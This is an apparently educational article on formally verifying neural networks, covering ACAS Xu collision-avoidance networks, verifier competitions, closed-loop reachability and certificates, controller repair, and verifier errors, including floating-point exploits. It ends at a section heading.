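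Branch and bound repeats this as long as necessary. The verifier computes a bound for each part of the problem and discards the part if the bound proves the constraint there. It also tests individual inputs and stops with a counterexample if one violates the constraint. It splits any part that is still undecided and continues with the pieces. The constraint is proved when no parts are left.

A verifier can divide the problem by splitting an input's range or by splitting a ReLU node into its active and inactive cases. Input splitting suits ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. It is infeasible for thousands of inputs, because cutting each range once would produce more than 2^1000 boxes. Node splitting has the advantage of always terminating, because a ReLU network with every node fixed as active or inactive is linear, and linear programming can decide each such case exactly.

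MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example of the combination. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses CROWN and α-CROWN together with β-CROWN, which uses the constraint from each node split to compute the bounds. According to MathWorks, CROWN and α-CROWN are incomplete on their own, but β-CROWN is complete for networks built only from piecewise linear functions such as ReLU. With the ACAS Xu settings, the verifier splits the input box, processes up to 1,000 pieces at a time, and switches to the tighter α-CROWN bounds when CROWN makes too little progress.

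### Why run times are hard to predict

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding such queries is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but a method that quickly decided every such query would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems, where none are known.

The proof shows how to disguise a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. If true is 1 and false is 0, "not c" is 1 − c, and a clause with the entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

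1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

For each clause, the network computes a value that is 1 if at least one of the three entries is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. It adds up these values for all n clauses, and the verifier must determine whether the sum can reach n. Further nodes keep each input very close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

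The theorem concerns the worst case, so verifiers can still do well on particular networks. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, includes networks that encode 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three verifiers solved all 100 problems in the 2025 round, while another solved 59 and the weakest solved 10.

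The difficulty of verification also depends on how a network is built, not just on what it computes. Another set of queries in the same competition came from ReluSplitter, a program that gives a network more ReLUs that could be either active or inactive without changing the function it computes. The best verifier in 2025 decided 78 percent of that set.

Proof time also grows with the size of the input box. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved local robustness around one ACAS Xu input in 6 seconds when each coordinate could vary by up to 0.01, in 221 seconds for 0.025 and in about four hours for 0.1. A wider box leaves more ReLUs that could be either active or inactive, and each of them can double the work.

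An engineer therefore cannot guarantee in advance that a proof will finish. A timeout is not evidence for or against the constraint, and recording it as "no violation found" would make it sound like a result. The engineer can split the input box into smaller boxes, run the verifier on each and list those that remain undecided. The claim then covers only the proved boxes, and the rest need another check.

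### The ten ACAS Xu properties in 2017

Before Reluplex, dedicated verifiers could handle networks with about 20 hidden nodes. General-purpose solvers did little better on ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues tested five of them on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit per query. Two solved none, another two solved two each, and the best solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

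The ten properties were much harder. The times below are totals over all the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Required behavior | Networks | Result in 2017 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" does not get the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
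| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 8 |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, flying away but slower: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
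| 8 | Large vertical separation, last advisory "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, last advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 6 |

Reluplex checked 171 pairs of a property and a network. It proved the property for 130 pairs, refuted it for 36 and left five undecided. The answers took about ten days of computing time. Property 7 timed out because it covers the full range of all five inputs, which means that most ReLUs can't be fixed as active or inactive at the start.

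The refutation of property 8 produced a counterexample, an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was supposed to copy. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the designers planned to retrain the network. A failed proof can thus give designers a specific input to train on, which a good average score in simulation does not.

These results are about single advisories. Property 3 held for all 42 networks, but researchers later found collisions when they simulated the networks together with the moving aircraft.

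### The state of the art in 2026

The most recent round of the competition took place in Lisbon in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 verifiers, which the organizers ran on rented computers of equal cost. The ACAS Xu part covers properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. This makes 186 queries, each with a time limit of 116 seconds.

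| Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Solved, of 186 | Solved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 186 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 186 | 185 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 186 | – |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 184 | 183 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 183 | 186 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 183 | 186 |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 179 | – |
| ACT | 132 | 46 | 178 | – |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 177 | 110 |
| n2v | 80 | 38 | 118 | – |
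| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 92 | – |

The table omits Agate because a late bug made its counterexamples unusable, and SobolBox because its positive answers are based on sampled inputs and so are not proofs. A few of the listed verifiers gave wrong answers on some queries, which is a reason to check a proof before relying on it.

The top three verifiers settled every query, including the five that Reluplex had left undecided. Part of the gain since 2017 comes from faster hardware, especially graphics processors. Better algorithms also matter, since nnenum solved 183 queries without a graphics processor. Vibecheck, a new verifier, came second in the overall ranking. Its two developers had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write it over two months.

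SuperSimple is deliberately basic. It looks for counterexamples by following the slope of the network's output, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It proved only 54 of the 139 provable queries, so for these networks most of the proofs depend on splitting. Its search found 38 of the 47 counterexamples. An engineer could reasonably run such a search first, because it takes little compute and a counterexample makes a proof attempt unnecessary.

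Not all 47 refutations reveal a fault, because the competition applies the first four properties to every network, including 15 combinations of property and network that Katz and colleagues had left out. For example, it applies property 3 to networks for aircraft with plenty of vertical separation. These networks were not meant to satisfy property 3, so one that gives "clear of conflict" violates it without being faulty.

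Proving a constraint on a single advisory no longer requires new research for a network of this size. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights and biases, while the largest network in the competition has 138 million. In 2025, α,β-CROWN decided all 18 queries about that large network, though some allowed only a single pixel of an image to change. For a set of much smaller image classifiers, Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of 60,000 robustness queries were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Difficulty depends less on the number of weights than on how many ReLUs can switch on or off within the input box and how close the constraint is to failing.

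Constraints that compare two decisions are also becoming easier to state. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the common language for queries, was released in 2026 and can describe two copies of a network side by side, which the first version could not. All the benchmarks in the competition's main track now use the new format.

### What local robustness leaves out

Robustness is a popular constraint because it needs no description of the correct behavior. The engineer picks an input, and the verifier checks whether the network gives the same advisory for all nearby inputs. A network can therefore pass the check even if that advisory is wrong.

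A proof of local robustness covers only the neighborhood of the chosen point. Katz and colleagues checked five arbitrary points on one ACAS Xu network. Around three of them, the advisory stayed the same for all input perturbations up to δ = 0.1. Around the other two, it stayed the same up to δ = 0.025 but changed for some perturbation within 0.05. Acceptable values of δ therefore have to be set separately for each point.

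Covering the whole input space would take roughly 3.2 million such boxes for one network and 144 million for all 45. The tolerance presumably refers to scaled inputs, since a single number cannot suit both feet and radians. On the scale that MathWorks uses for these networks, δ = 0.025 corresponds to about 1,500 feet of distance and 9 degrees of angle. Each box then spans about a twentieth of the range of each of the five inputs, which gives 20⁵ boxes per network. Many of these boxes would contain a boundary between two advisories, where no network is robust.

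The more serious omission is that local robustness doesn't check whether the network's advisory at the chosen point is correct. If the network gives "clear of conflict" where it should order a turn, a proof of robustness shows that it gives the same wrong advisory throughout the neighborhood. This could realistically happen with ACAS Xu, since Boniol and colleagues found that the networks often disagree with the lookup tables in states where the tables order a turn.

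An engineer can close this gap by taking the required advisory from the lookup table or an expert rather than from the network. The query has the same box and equations, and only the advisory in the output condition may differ. A proof then shows that the network gives the right advisory throughout the box, as the proof of property 5 does for a nearby intruder on the left. This requires someone to know the right advisory for every point in the box, so the box must not extend into a region where a different turn would be correct.

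## Proving that the controlled system stays safe

Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the ACAS Xu networks never give "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran later found encounters in which networks from the same set steer the aircraft into a collision. Both results can be true because the proof covers a single advisory, while the encounters span about a minute of flight.

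The best available decision can still come too late to keep a system safe. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) gives the example of a car approaching an obstacle too fast to brake in time. The car's present state is safe because it has not hit anything yet, but the mistake was made several decisions earlier. Decisions can also cancel each other out. Turning either left or right might avoid an intruder, but an aircraft that alternates between the two every second flies almost straight ahead.

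### What a closed-loop proof has to specify

*Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying systems with a network in the loop, lists what an engineer has to fix before attempting a proof. For the collision-avoidance network, the main items are:

- the plant equations, which give the motion of both aircraft under each advisory
- the starting set, meaning every combination of positions, headings and speeds from which an encounter may begin
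- the disturbances, such as wind
- the time step between advisories, here one second
- the time horizon, or how long the constraint has to hold
- the unsafe states, here a horizontal distance under 500 feet without vertical separation

The plant equations usually treat an aircraft as a point with constant speed v and heading φ:

dx/dt = v cos φ, dy/dt = v sin φ, dφ/dt = u

The advisory sets the turn rate u, which stays constant until the next advisory.

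Changing any of these items changes the claim. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four verification tools on the same problems, including a pendulum whose controller acts every 0.05 seconds. Three tools proved that the pendulum stays within its limits. The fourth, which assumes that the network reacts continuously, found a violation.

### Forward reachability

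The most common method follows the reachable set, all the states that the system can get to, from one decision to the next:

1. Bound the network's outputs over the current set of states, for example with CROWN.
2. Put the states and the output bounds into the plant equations, and compute a set that contains every possible state up to the next decision.
3. Check whether this set touches the unsafe states.
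4. Repeat until the time horizon.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) writes one round of this as X̂ₜ₊₁ ⊇ g(Xₜ), where g combines the network and the plant. The computed set X̂ₜ₊₁ is an over-approximation, so it contains every state the system can reach in that round and possibly some it can't. If it never includes an unsafe state, the real system never enters one. If it does include one, the result is inconclusive, because the real system may be unable to reach that state.

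A system with one variable shows the method at its best. Let

x′ = 0.5x + u

where x′ is the value of x one step later and u is the network's output. The constraint is that |x| never exceeds 1. Suppose a verifier has proved that |u| ≤ 0.2 whenever |x| ≤ 1, which is an ordinary input-output property. If |x| ≤ 1 at the start, then

|x′| ≤ 0.5 · 1 + 0.2 = 0.7

The new set lies inside the old one, so the same bound on u applies at every later step. One round of calculation therefore proves that |x| never exceeds 1. The proof also holds if the plant equation is off by up to 0.3 per step, the difference between 0.7 and 1.

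Kresse and colleagues use the same rule for larger systems. If the reachable set at one step lies inside the set from the step before, and the system has not reached an unsafe state by then, the proof holds for all time.

Often the computed set grows instead. Suppose x′ = x + u, where |x| ≤ 1 at the start and the network computes u = −0.5x, so that x halves at every step. A method that bounds x and u separately gives |u| ≤ 0.5 and therefore |x′| ≤ 1.5. This bound grows by half at every step and exceeds 57 after ten steps, when |x| is actually at most 0.001. As with interval arithmetic on a single network, the bound is too loose because the calculation does not account for u's dependence on x. The error is worse in a closed loop because each step starts from the inflated result of the last.

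Verification tools use formulas that relate the network's output to the system's state. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between CROWN bounds for the network and Taylor models (polynomials with an added margin of error) for the plant. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces also tightens the bounds but takes more computation.

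In collision avoidance, when a set of states straddles the boundary between two advisories, the aircraft may turn or not turn, and the tool has to follow both possibilities. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, work through a case with two possible advisories at each step. Combining every set with every advisory produces 781,250 sets after ten steps. Recording which advisory belongs to which set reduces this to 512, but the number still doubles at every step.

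Dividing the possible encounters into a grid keeps the number of stored states from growing with the number of paths, because the computer stores each cell only once. Irfan, Julian and colleagues used this method in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. A verifier determined which advisories the networks could give in each cell, and the equations of motion determined which cells the aircraft could reach a second later. The result was inconclusive with 6.9 million cells, but 34.6 million were enough to prove that the aircraft would be at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when they lost vertical separation.

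That proof covers only one pair of speeds, 186 and 142 feet per second, and assumes exact turn rates. When Irfan and colleagues let both aircraft's turn rates vary by 0.1 degrees per second, the guaranteed distance fell to 819 feet. At 0.2 degrees per second it was 475 feet, too little to rule out a collision. The networks in this experiment were not locally robust everywhere, and one was robust in only 67 percent of the sampled volume. A network can therefore fail a robustness check and still keep the aircraft safe, because a different advisory in a small region may do no harm, or the next advisory may correct it.

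### Backward reachability

The search can also start from the collision and work backward to the states that lead to it. This saves computation when most encounters are harmless, because the computer never has to follow them.

*DRIP* (2022) defines two sets for a target such as the collision states. The backprojection set contains every state that the given controller takes into the target in t steps. The backreachable set contains every state from which some choice of actions could lead to the target, so it is at least as large.

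Nobody can simply run a network in reverse, because many inputs give the same output. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) gets around this in three steps:

1. Ignore the network. Using only the limits on the actions, compute a box that contains every state from which some action leads to the target in one step.
2. Bound the network's output over that box.
3. Shrink the box to the states from which an action within those bounds leads to the target.

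The computed set contains the whole one-step backprojection set, and the calculation can be repeated from it to cover earlier steps. If none of these sets overlaps the set of initial states, the system is safe up to the chosen horizon. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) extends the procedure to nonlinear plant equations by enclosing them in piecewise-linear bounds.

In the one-variable example, suppose the actuator can never deliver more than 0.2 and that x > 1 is unsafe. The next state can exceed 1 only if 0.5x + 0.2 > 1, which means x > 1.6. Every such state is already unsafe, so no safe state leads to an unsafe one.

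Whether the backward set may be too large or too small depends on the constraint. To prove that the aircraft avoids a collision, the engineer must include every state that can lead to one, so the set may be larger than the exact set. To prove that the aircraft gets back to its route, the engineer computes backward from the route and must include only states that lead there, so the set may be smaller than the exact set. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) provides algorithms for both kinds of set and combines them with forward reachability, so the forward and backward computations each cover a shorter part of the trajectory.

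### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A certificate replaces the step-by-step calculation with a single function of the state. A barrier certificate is a function B that meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0, where x′ is the state after the controller's next action

The system starts where B is at most zero and can never leave that region, so it never reaches an unsafe state. In continuous time, the third condition often takes the form ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ 0, where f gives the plant's rate of change and π(x) is the network's action. This ensures that B never increases along any path.

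For the one-variable example, B(x) = x² − 1 works. It is at most zero when |x| ≤ 1 and positive when |x| > 1. The bound |x′| ≤ 0.7 gives B(x′) ≤ 0.49 − 1 = −0.51, so the third condition holds too.

A Lyapunov certificate proves that the system approaches a desired state x*. It is a continuous function V with

- V(x*) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other state
- V(x′) < V(x) whenever x is not x*

These conditions have to hold on a bounded region that the system cannot leave, and the controller and plant must respond continuously.

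The bound |u| ≤ 0.2 is too weak for such a proof, because a network that always outputs 0.2 drives x to 0.4 and keeps it there. The stronger bound |u| ≤ 0.2|x| is enough. It gives |x′| ≤ 0.7|x|, so V(x) = x² falls by at least 51 percent at every step. It also guarantees that |x| is below 0.1 after seven steps.

Finding a suitable function is usually harder than checking it. Many researchers train a second network to serve as B and then try to prove that it meets the conditions. A ReLU network's slope is undefined at its bends, which complicates the condition on ∇B. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for these networks, with an algorithm that can prove a certificate valid or refute it. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose certificates and an automatic solver or the proof checker Lean checks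 them, so the guarantee doesn't depend on trusting the language model.

A failed search for a certificate proves nothing about the system. For example, *LLM2Cert* cites a 2026 paper on a stable system with two variables that has no polynomial Lyapunov function. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues found that, in settings like theirs, work on certificates that hold without a time limit had not gone beyond neural controllers with about 30 nodes. Engineers can also use a certificate as a monitor by evaluating it during operation.

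### Reducing a flight to single decisions

Verifiers that analyze only the network are much faster than closed-loop tools, so it helps to reason about motion once, in advance, and leave the verifier only single decisions to check. Researchers have tried this on VerticalCAS, a simplified public system that orders climbs and descents instead of turns. It has nine advisories and nine networks, one for each previous advisory.

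Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, call an advisory "safeable" if the system can still prevent a collision after the aircraft has followed it for one second in the worst permitted way. If the network gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an aircraft that starts in a safeable situation never collides. This is an input-output property, but its regions have curved edges, so the researchers replaced the curves with straight lines. They then cut the regions into slices and sent 42,032 queries to Reluplex. Of these, 3,957 (about 9 percent) returned a counterexample, most often with "clear of conflict" as the advisory. Some of those counterexamples may be harmless because the straight lines slightly enlarge the forbidden regions.

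Teuber and colleagues make the reasoning about motion more rigorous with differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with physical processes. Their example is a car following another that drives at constant speed. If the gap closes at speed w and full braking reduces w at rate b, the car needs a gap of at least w²/(2b) to avoid a crash. For a closing speed of 10 meters per second and braking of 5 meters per second squared, that is 10 meters.

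The control envelope, which defines the permitted actions, allows an action only if enough braking distance remains at the next decision. The envelope is first proved safe with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. A formula for the permitted actions is then derived from the proof, and a network verifier checks the network against this formula.

Suppose the car decides once a second and the gap is 15 meters. Coasting for one second would shrink the gap to 5 meters, but the car needs 10, so the envelope forbids it. A network that coasts here fails the check, even though the car would not crash within that second.

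The term w² makes the formula nonlinear, so Teuber and colleagues enclose such terms between straight lines, use an ordinary verifier to search for counterexamples, and check each region it finds against the exact formula. Without the exact check, the method would have failed to prove one of the VerticalCAS networks safe.

The method was applied to eight of the nine VerticalCAS networks, for intruders in level flight and excluding "clear of conflict" advisories. The networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of counterexamples each. In one counterexample, the advisory changes from a climb to a strong descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. Even the two networks that passed have counterexamples when the intruder is climbing or descending.

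Safety over unlimited time can therefore be proved for a system controlled by a network of 270 ReLU nodes, but only where someone has already worked out a safe envelope. The proof doesn't cover situations outside the envelope, such as a car that is already too close to stop.

### Real collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

Bak and Tran set out to prove the whole ACAS Xu prototype safe. They made every assumption in its favor:

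- the sensors are perfect
- the aircraft follows each advisory instantly and exactly
- both aircraft keep a constant speed
- the intruder flies straight

A real system has to cope with much more, but one that fails under these assumptions has no excuse.

Their method avoids bounding the network over a continuous set. It rounds the state to a grid before the network sees it, which they call state quantization. Every state in a grid cell then gets the same advisory, and running the network once is enough to find out which. The search works backward:

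1. Divide all collision states into small sets.
2. For each set, assume an advisory and compute exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier. This is possible because the equations become linear once the turn rate is fixed.
3. Round those earlier states to the grid, run the network on each, and keep the ones where it gives the assumed advisory.
4. Repeat until no states are left or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range and therefore a legitimate start.

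If the search runs out of states for every set, the system with rounding is safe. If it reaches a legitimate starting state, Bak and Tran replay the encounter using the original networks without rounding. If the replay doesn't end in a collision, they make the grid finer and search again.

The first attempt used steps of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. Covering the collision states took 1,267,200 partitions, the product of 4 position cells, 11 speeds for the unmanned aircraft, 12 for the intruder, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 kinds of vertical motion. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and collisions also occurred with the original networks.

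The most troubling case is a tail chase, in which an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second approaches the unmanned aircraft from behind at the same altitude. The unmanned aircraft is flying at 114 feet per second and has already cleared the intruder's path. Without a turn, the two would pass about 4,300 feet apart, based on the published starting values. But when the intruder is 54,500 feet away, the network commands a weak right turn. It continues to command right turns for 54 seconds, until the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

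A collision rate averaged over many encounters can hide this kind of failure, since a system may prevent far more collisions than it causes. This example shows that the aircraft can come within 500 feet of an intruder, which the constraint forbids, at speeds for which the designers trained the networks. Those speeds are extreme, about 78 and 750 miles per hour, so the example is weak evidence of how often the networks would fail in ordinary traffic.

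In another collision, the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the end, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft. There the angle θ jumps from −π to π, although the geometry has barely changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump in θ the likely cause. An engineer could look for such a fault without a proof by comparing the network's advisories on the two sides of the jump.

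Most of the failures involved a slow unmanned aircraft and a fast intruder, so they restricted the unmanned aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and tried again. The proof then succeeded, after 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found another real collision, which random simulation had missed.

The successful proof covers only the system with rounding. An aircraft that relies on the proof has to round its inputs the same way, because the original networks may give different advisories between grid points. The proof also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 1,200 feet per second each cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in about 0.4 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets would close this gap. A speed of 1,000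 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than most unmanned aircraft fly.

Earlier proofs covered less. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved collision avoidance for VerticalCAS and for HorizontalCAS, a simpler system similar to ACAS Xu, with smaller networks. According to Bak and Tran, the HorizontalCAS analysis fixed the aircraft speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second and took 227 processor-hours to check 74 million partitions. At the same speeds, their method proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe, again with rounding, in 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors.

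Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used the original networks without rounding. They analyzed ten encounters at equal altitude, which involve 5 of the 45 networks, and two tools found all ten safe. One tool took 172 seconds per encounter on average and the other about 39 hours. The faster tool replaces the flight equations with local linear approximations, so its results are proofs only if it accounts for the approximation error. In each encounter, speeds and headings were fixed, and the unmanned aircraft could start anywhere in a strip 10,000 feet by 400 feet, which is about 0.03 percent of the area within the system's range. The collisions Bak and Tran found start elsewhere, so they are compatible with these results.

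### What closed-loop tools could prove in 2026

Sasaki and colleagues report on the 2026 round of ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of closed-loop verification tools. The round included four tools and 12 benchmark problems. The starting sets are very small, and no problem runs for more than 40 seconds.

| Problem | Starting set | Horizon | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | intruder 129 to 133 ft below, one of four descent rates | 10 s | proved for some rates, refuted for others |
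| Cruise control | own position within 1 m, lead car's within 20 m, speeds within 0.2 m/s | 5 s | all four tools proved it |
| Robot navigation | a square 0.2 units wide, robot at rest | 6 s | proved for both controllers |
| Quadrotor altitude | positions and speeds between −0.4 and 0.4 | 5 s | two tools proved it, a third could not |
| Pole balanced on a cart | cart position between −0.1 and 0.1, similar limits on the rest | 10 s | one tool proved it, for a smaller set |
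| Spacecraft docking | a square 36 m wide, speeds up to 0.28 m/s in each direction | 40 s | unresolved |

The smaller set for the balanced pole is 40 percent as wide in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3 percent of the original volume. For docking, one tool found a proof after halving the range of starting speeds. Simulations of the full docking problem looked safe, but the computed sets grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues also attribute the difficulty to the docking constraint, a speed limit that varies nonlinearly with distance.

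In the VerticalCAS problem, the aircraft descends toward an intruder and must never come within 100 feet of it vertically. For some advisories, such as an ordinary order to climb, the pilot may choose among three accelerations from a quarter to a third of gravity. The tools proved that the constraint holds at a descent rate of 19.5 feet per second and fails at 25.5 and 28.5. At 22.5, it held when the pilot always chose the middle acceleration but failed when the pilot chose the worst one.

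The benchmark's equations explain much of this pattern. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, comes within 100 feet of it after two seconds even if it immediately accelerates upward at a third of gravity. No network could have satisfied the constraint from there, so this refutation comes from a badly chosen starting set, not a fault in the network. The positive results cover only two fixed rules for choosing the pilot's accelerations, although the constraint should hold for every sequence the pilot might choose.

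How a controller was trained can matter more than which tool checks it. The navigation problem has two controllers of the same size that must steer a robot around an obstacle. The first was trained in the standard way, and the second on whole sets of inputs so that small differences in the state would have little effect on its actions. The tool CORA proved the constraint for the second controller in 2.3 seconds and for the first in 412 seconds. Another tool proved it only for the second. An engineer who expects to need a closed-loop proof should therefore plan for it before training.

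All the networks in the comparison have at most a thousand nodes and five hidden layers, and the list of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025. Progress on closed-loop proofs has been much slower than on proofs about networks alone.

### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

An engineer cannot tell from a failed closed-loop proof which of the controller's decisions to change. Changing the last action before the violation may not help if the aircraft or car could no longer avoid it by then, and retraining the whole network can introduce new faults elsewhere.

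Kresse and colleagues use the failed proof to find the repair. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and choose one action for each:

1. Follow the reachable set forward until the controller's action in some set of states may lead to a violation.
2. Try other actions there. If none is safe, go back one step and look for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer, and so on.
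3. Combine the repairs. Since each cell has only one action, two repairs can conflict, and the program searches for an assignment that satisfies all of them.
4. Resume the proof from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The program may end without an answer, but any controller it returns comes with a proof. On cruise control, it repaired all five controllers and proved that they stay safe indefinitely. The proofs cover about 96 percent of the states in which the car is closing a gap of under 100 units and can still avoid a crash. Repair and proof took about 19 seconds when the program was given only the rule against crashing, and 2 seconds when it was also given the states from which a crash is inevitable. For one controller type, retraining on the failures took 25 seconds and changed the controller's actions in 97 percent of cells, while the 2-second repair changed them in 8 percent.

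ReachECO also repaired three docking controllers and proved them safe until docking. The ARCH-COMP docking problem uses a different controller, so it remains open.

In a third experiment, a simulated car had completed 1,000 random runs without a violation, but the proof still failed. The program changed 39 cells in 42 seconds to make it succeed. Some of those cells cover states that the car almost never visited. The random runs may have missed a rare fault there, or the over-approximation may have caused a false alarm, in which case the program changed behavior that was already safe. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell which. All three test systems have few dimensions. The method also requires a controller built from cells, so it does not apply directly to the original ACAS Xu networks.

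## Checking that a proof holds for the deployed controller

A verifier proves a statement about a mathematical function, but the aircraft carries a file of rounded numbers, software that reads the file, and a processor that adds the numbers in whatever order is fastest. A closed-loop proof also represents the aircraft itself with equations. An assessor given such a proof has to check that the verifier's result is correct, and then that the function matches the deployed controller and the equations match the real aircraft.

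### Errors in the verifier

Leading verifiers are large programs written for speed, and they have bugs. A false proof is harder to notice than a false counterexample, which does little harm because anyone can check it by running the network on that input.

For this reason, VNN-COMP, the yearly verifier competition, includes queries with known answers. In one benchmark, half of the 100 logic puzzles have a solution. In another, SoundnessBench, every query contains a deliberately planted counterexample that is hard for standard searches to find, so a verifier that reports a proof for any of them probably has a bug.

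Kaulen and colleagues counted the wrong answers in the 2025 round in two ways. In the first count, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the constraint when they ran the network themselves. In the second, they also accepted counterexamples that came within one millionth of violating it. They added the second count because machines rounded differently, so some counterexamples violated the constraint on one machine but not on another.

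| Verifier | Wrong in 2025, no tolerance | Wrong in 2025, tolerance of one millionth | Wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The verifiers' answers are the same in both 2025 columns, and only the acceptance rule differs. A reported proof counts as wrong if another verifier submits an accepted counterexample, so a looser rule counts more proofs as wrong. For example, the network from the proof by hand, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has a highest output of exactly 1, so the constraint y ≤ 1 is true. But under the tolerance an output of 1 counts as a violation, so a correct proof of the constraint is counted as wrong.

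Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must now meet the input condition exactly, and one fixed software version computes the output. A counterexample that misses a violation by up to 0.0001 still earns points but no longer counts against another verifier's proof. The 2026 figures also come from a different set of queries. All the counts include missing counterexamples, so none of them is a rate of false proofs. Vibecheck, the verifier written with an AI coding tool, had no wrong answers.

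Running a second verifier is an easy way to catch ordinary bugs. However, most verifiers treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, and a second verifier does not help if it relies on the same false assumption.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractions in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which the computer rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The result depends on the order of the additions, and neither answer is the true sum, 1,008.

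The same happens in single precision, the 32-bit format that most networks use. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. A typical hidden node in an ACAS Xu network adds 50 products and a bias, and the network's equations do not specify the order in which to add them.

These errors are normally tiny and matter only when two scores are almost equal. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, gave an early demonstration that someone can find such cases on purpose. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on image classifiers trained to be robust:

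1. Darken an image until the verifier only just reports that the network is robust around it.
2. Have the verifier find the permitted variation that comes closest to changing the classification.
3. Add random changes of about 0.0000002 to the pixels, whose values run from 0 to 1, until the running network gives a different answer.

Jia and Rinard's search produced a pair of images that disproves a verifier's result. They had to search separately for each of five ways that PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, can compute the same layer, because each way had its own pattern of rounding errors. They also constructed a network for which the verifier CROWN produced a false result.

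### The deployed file and hardware

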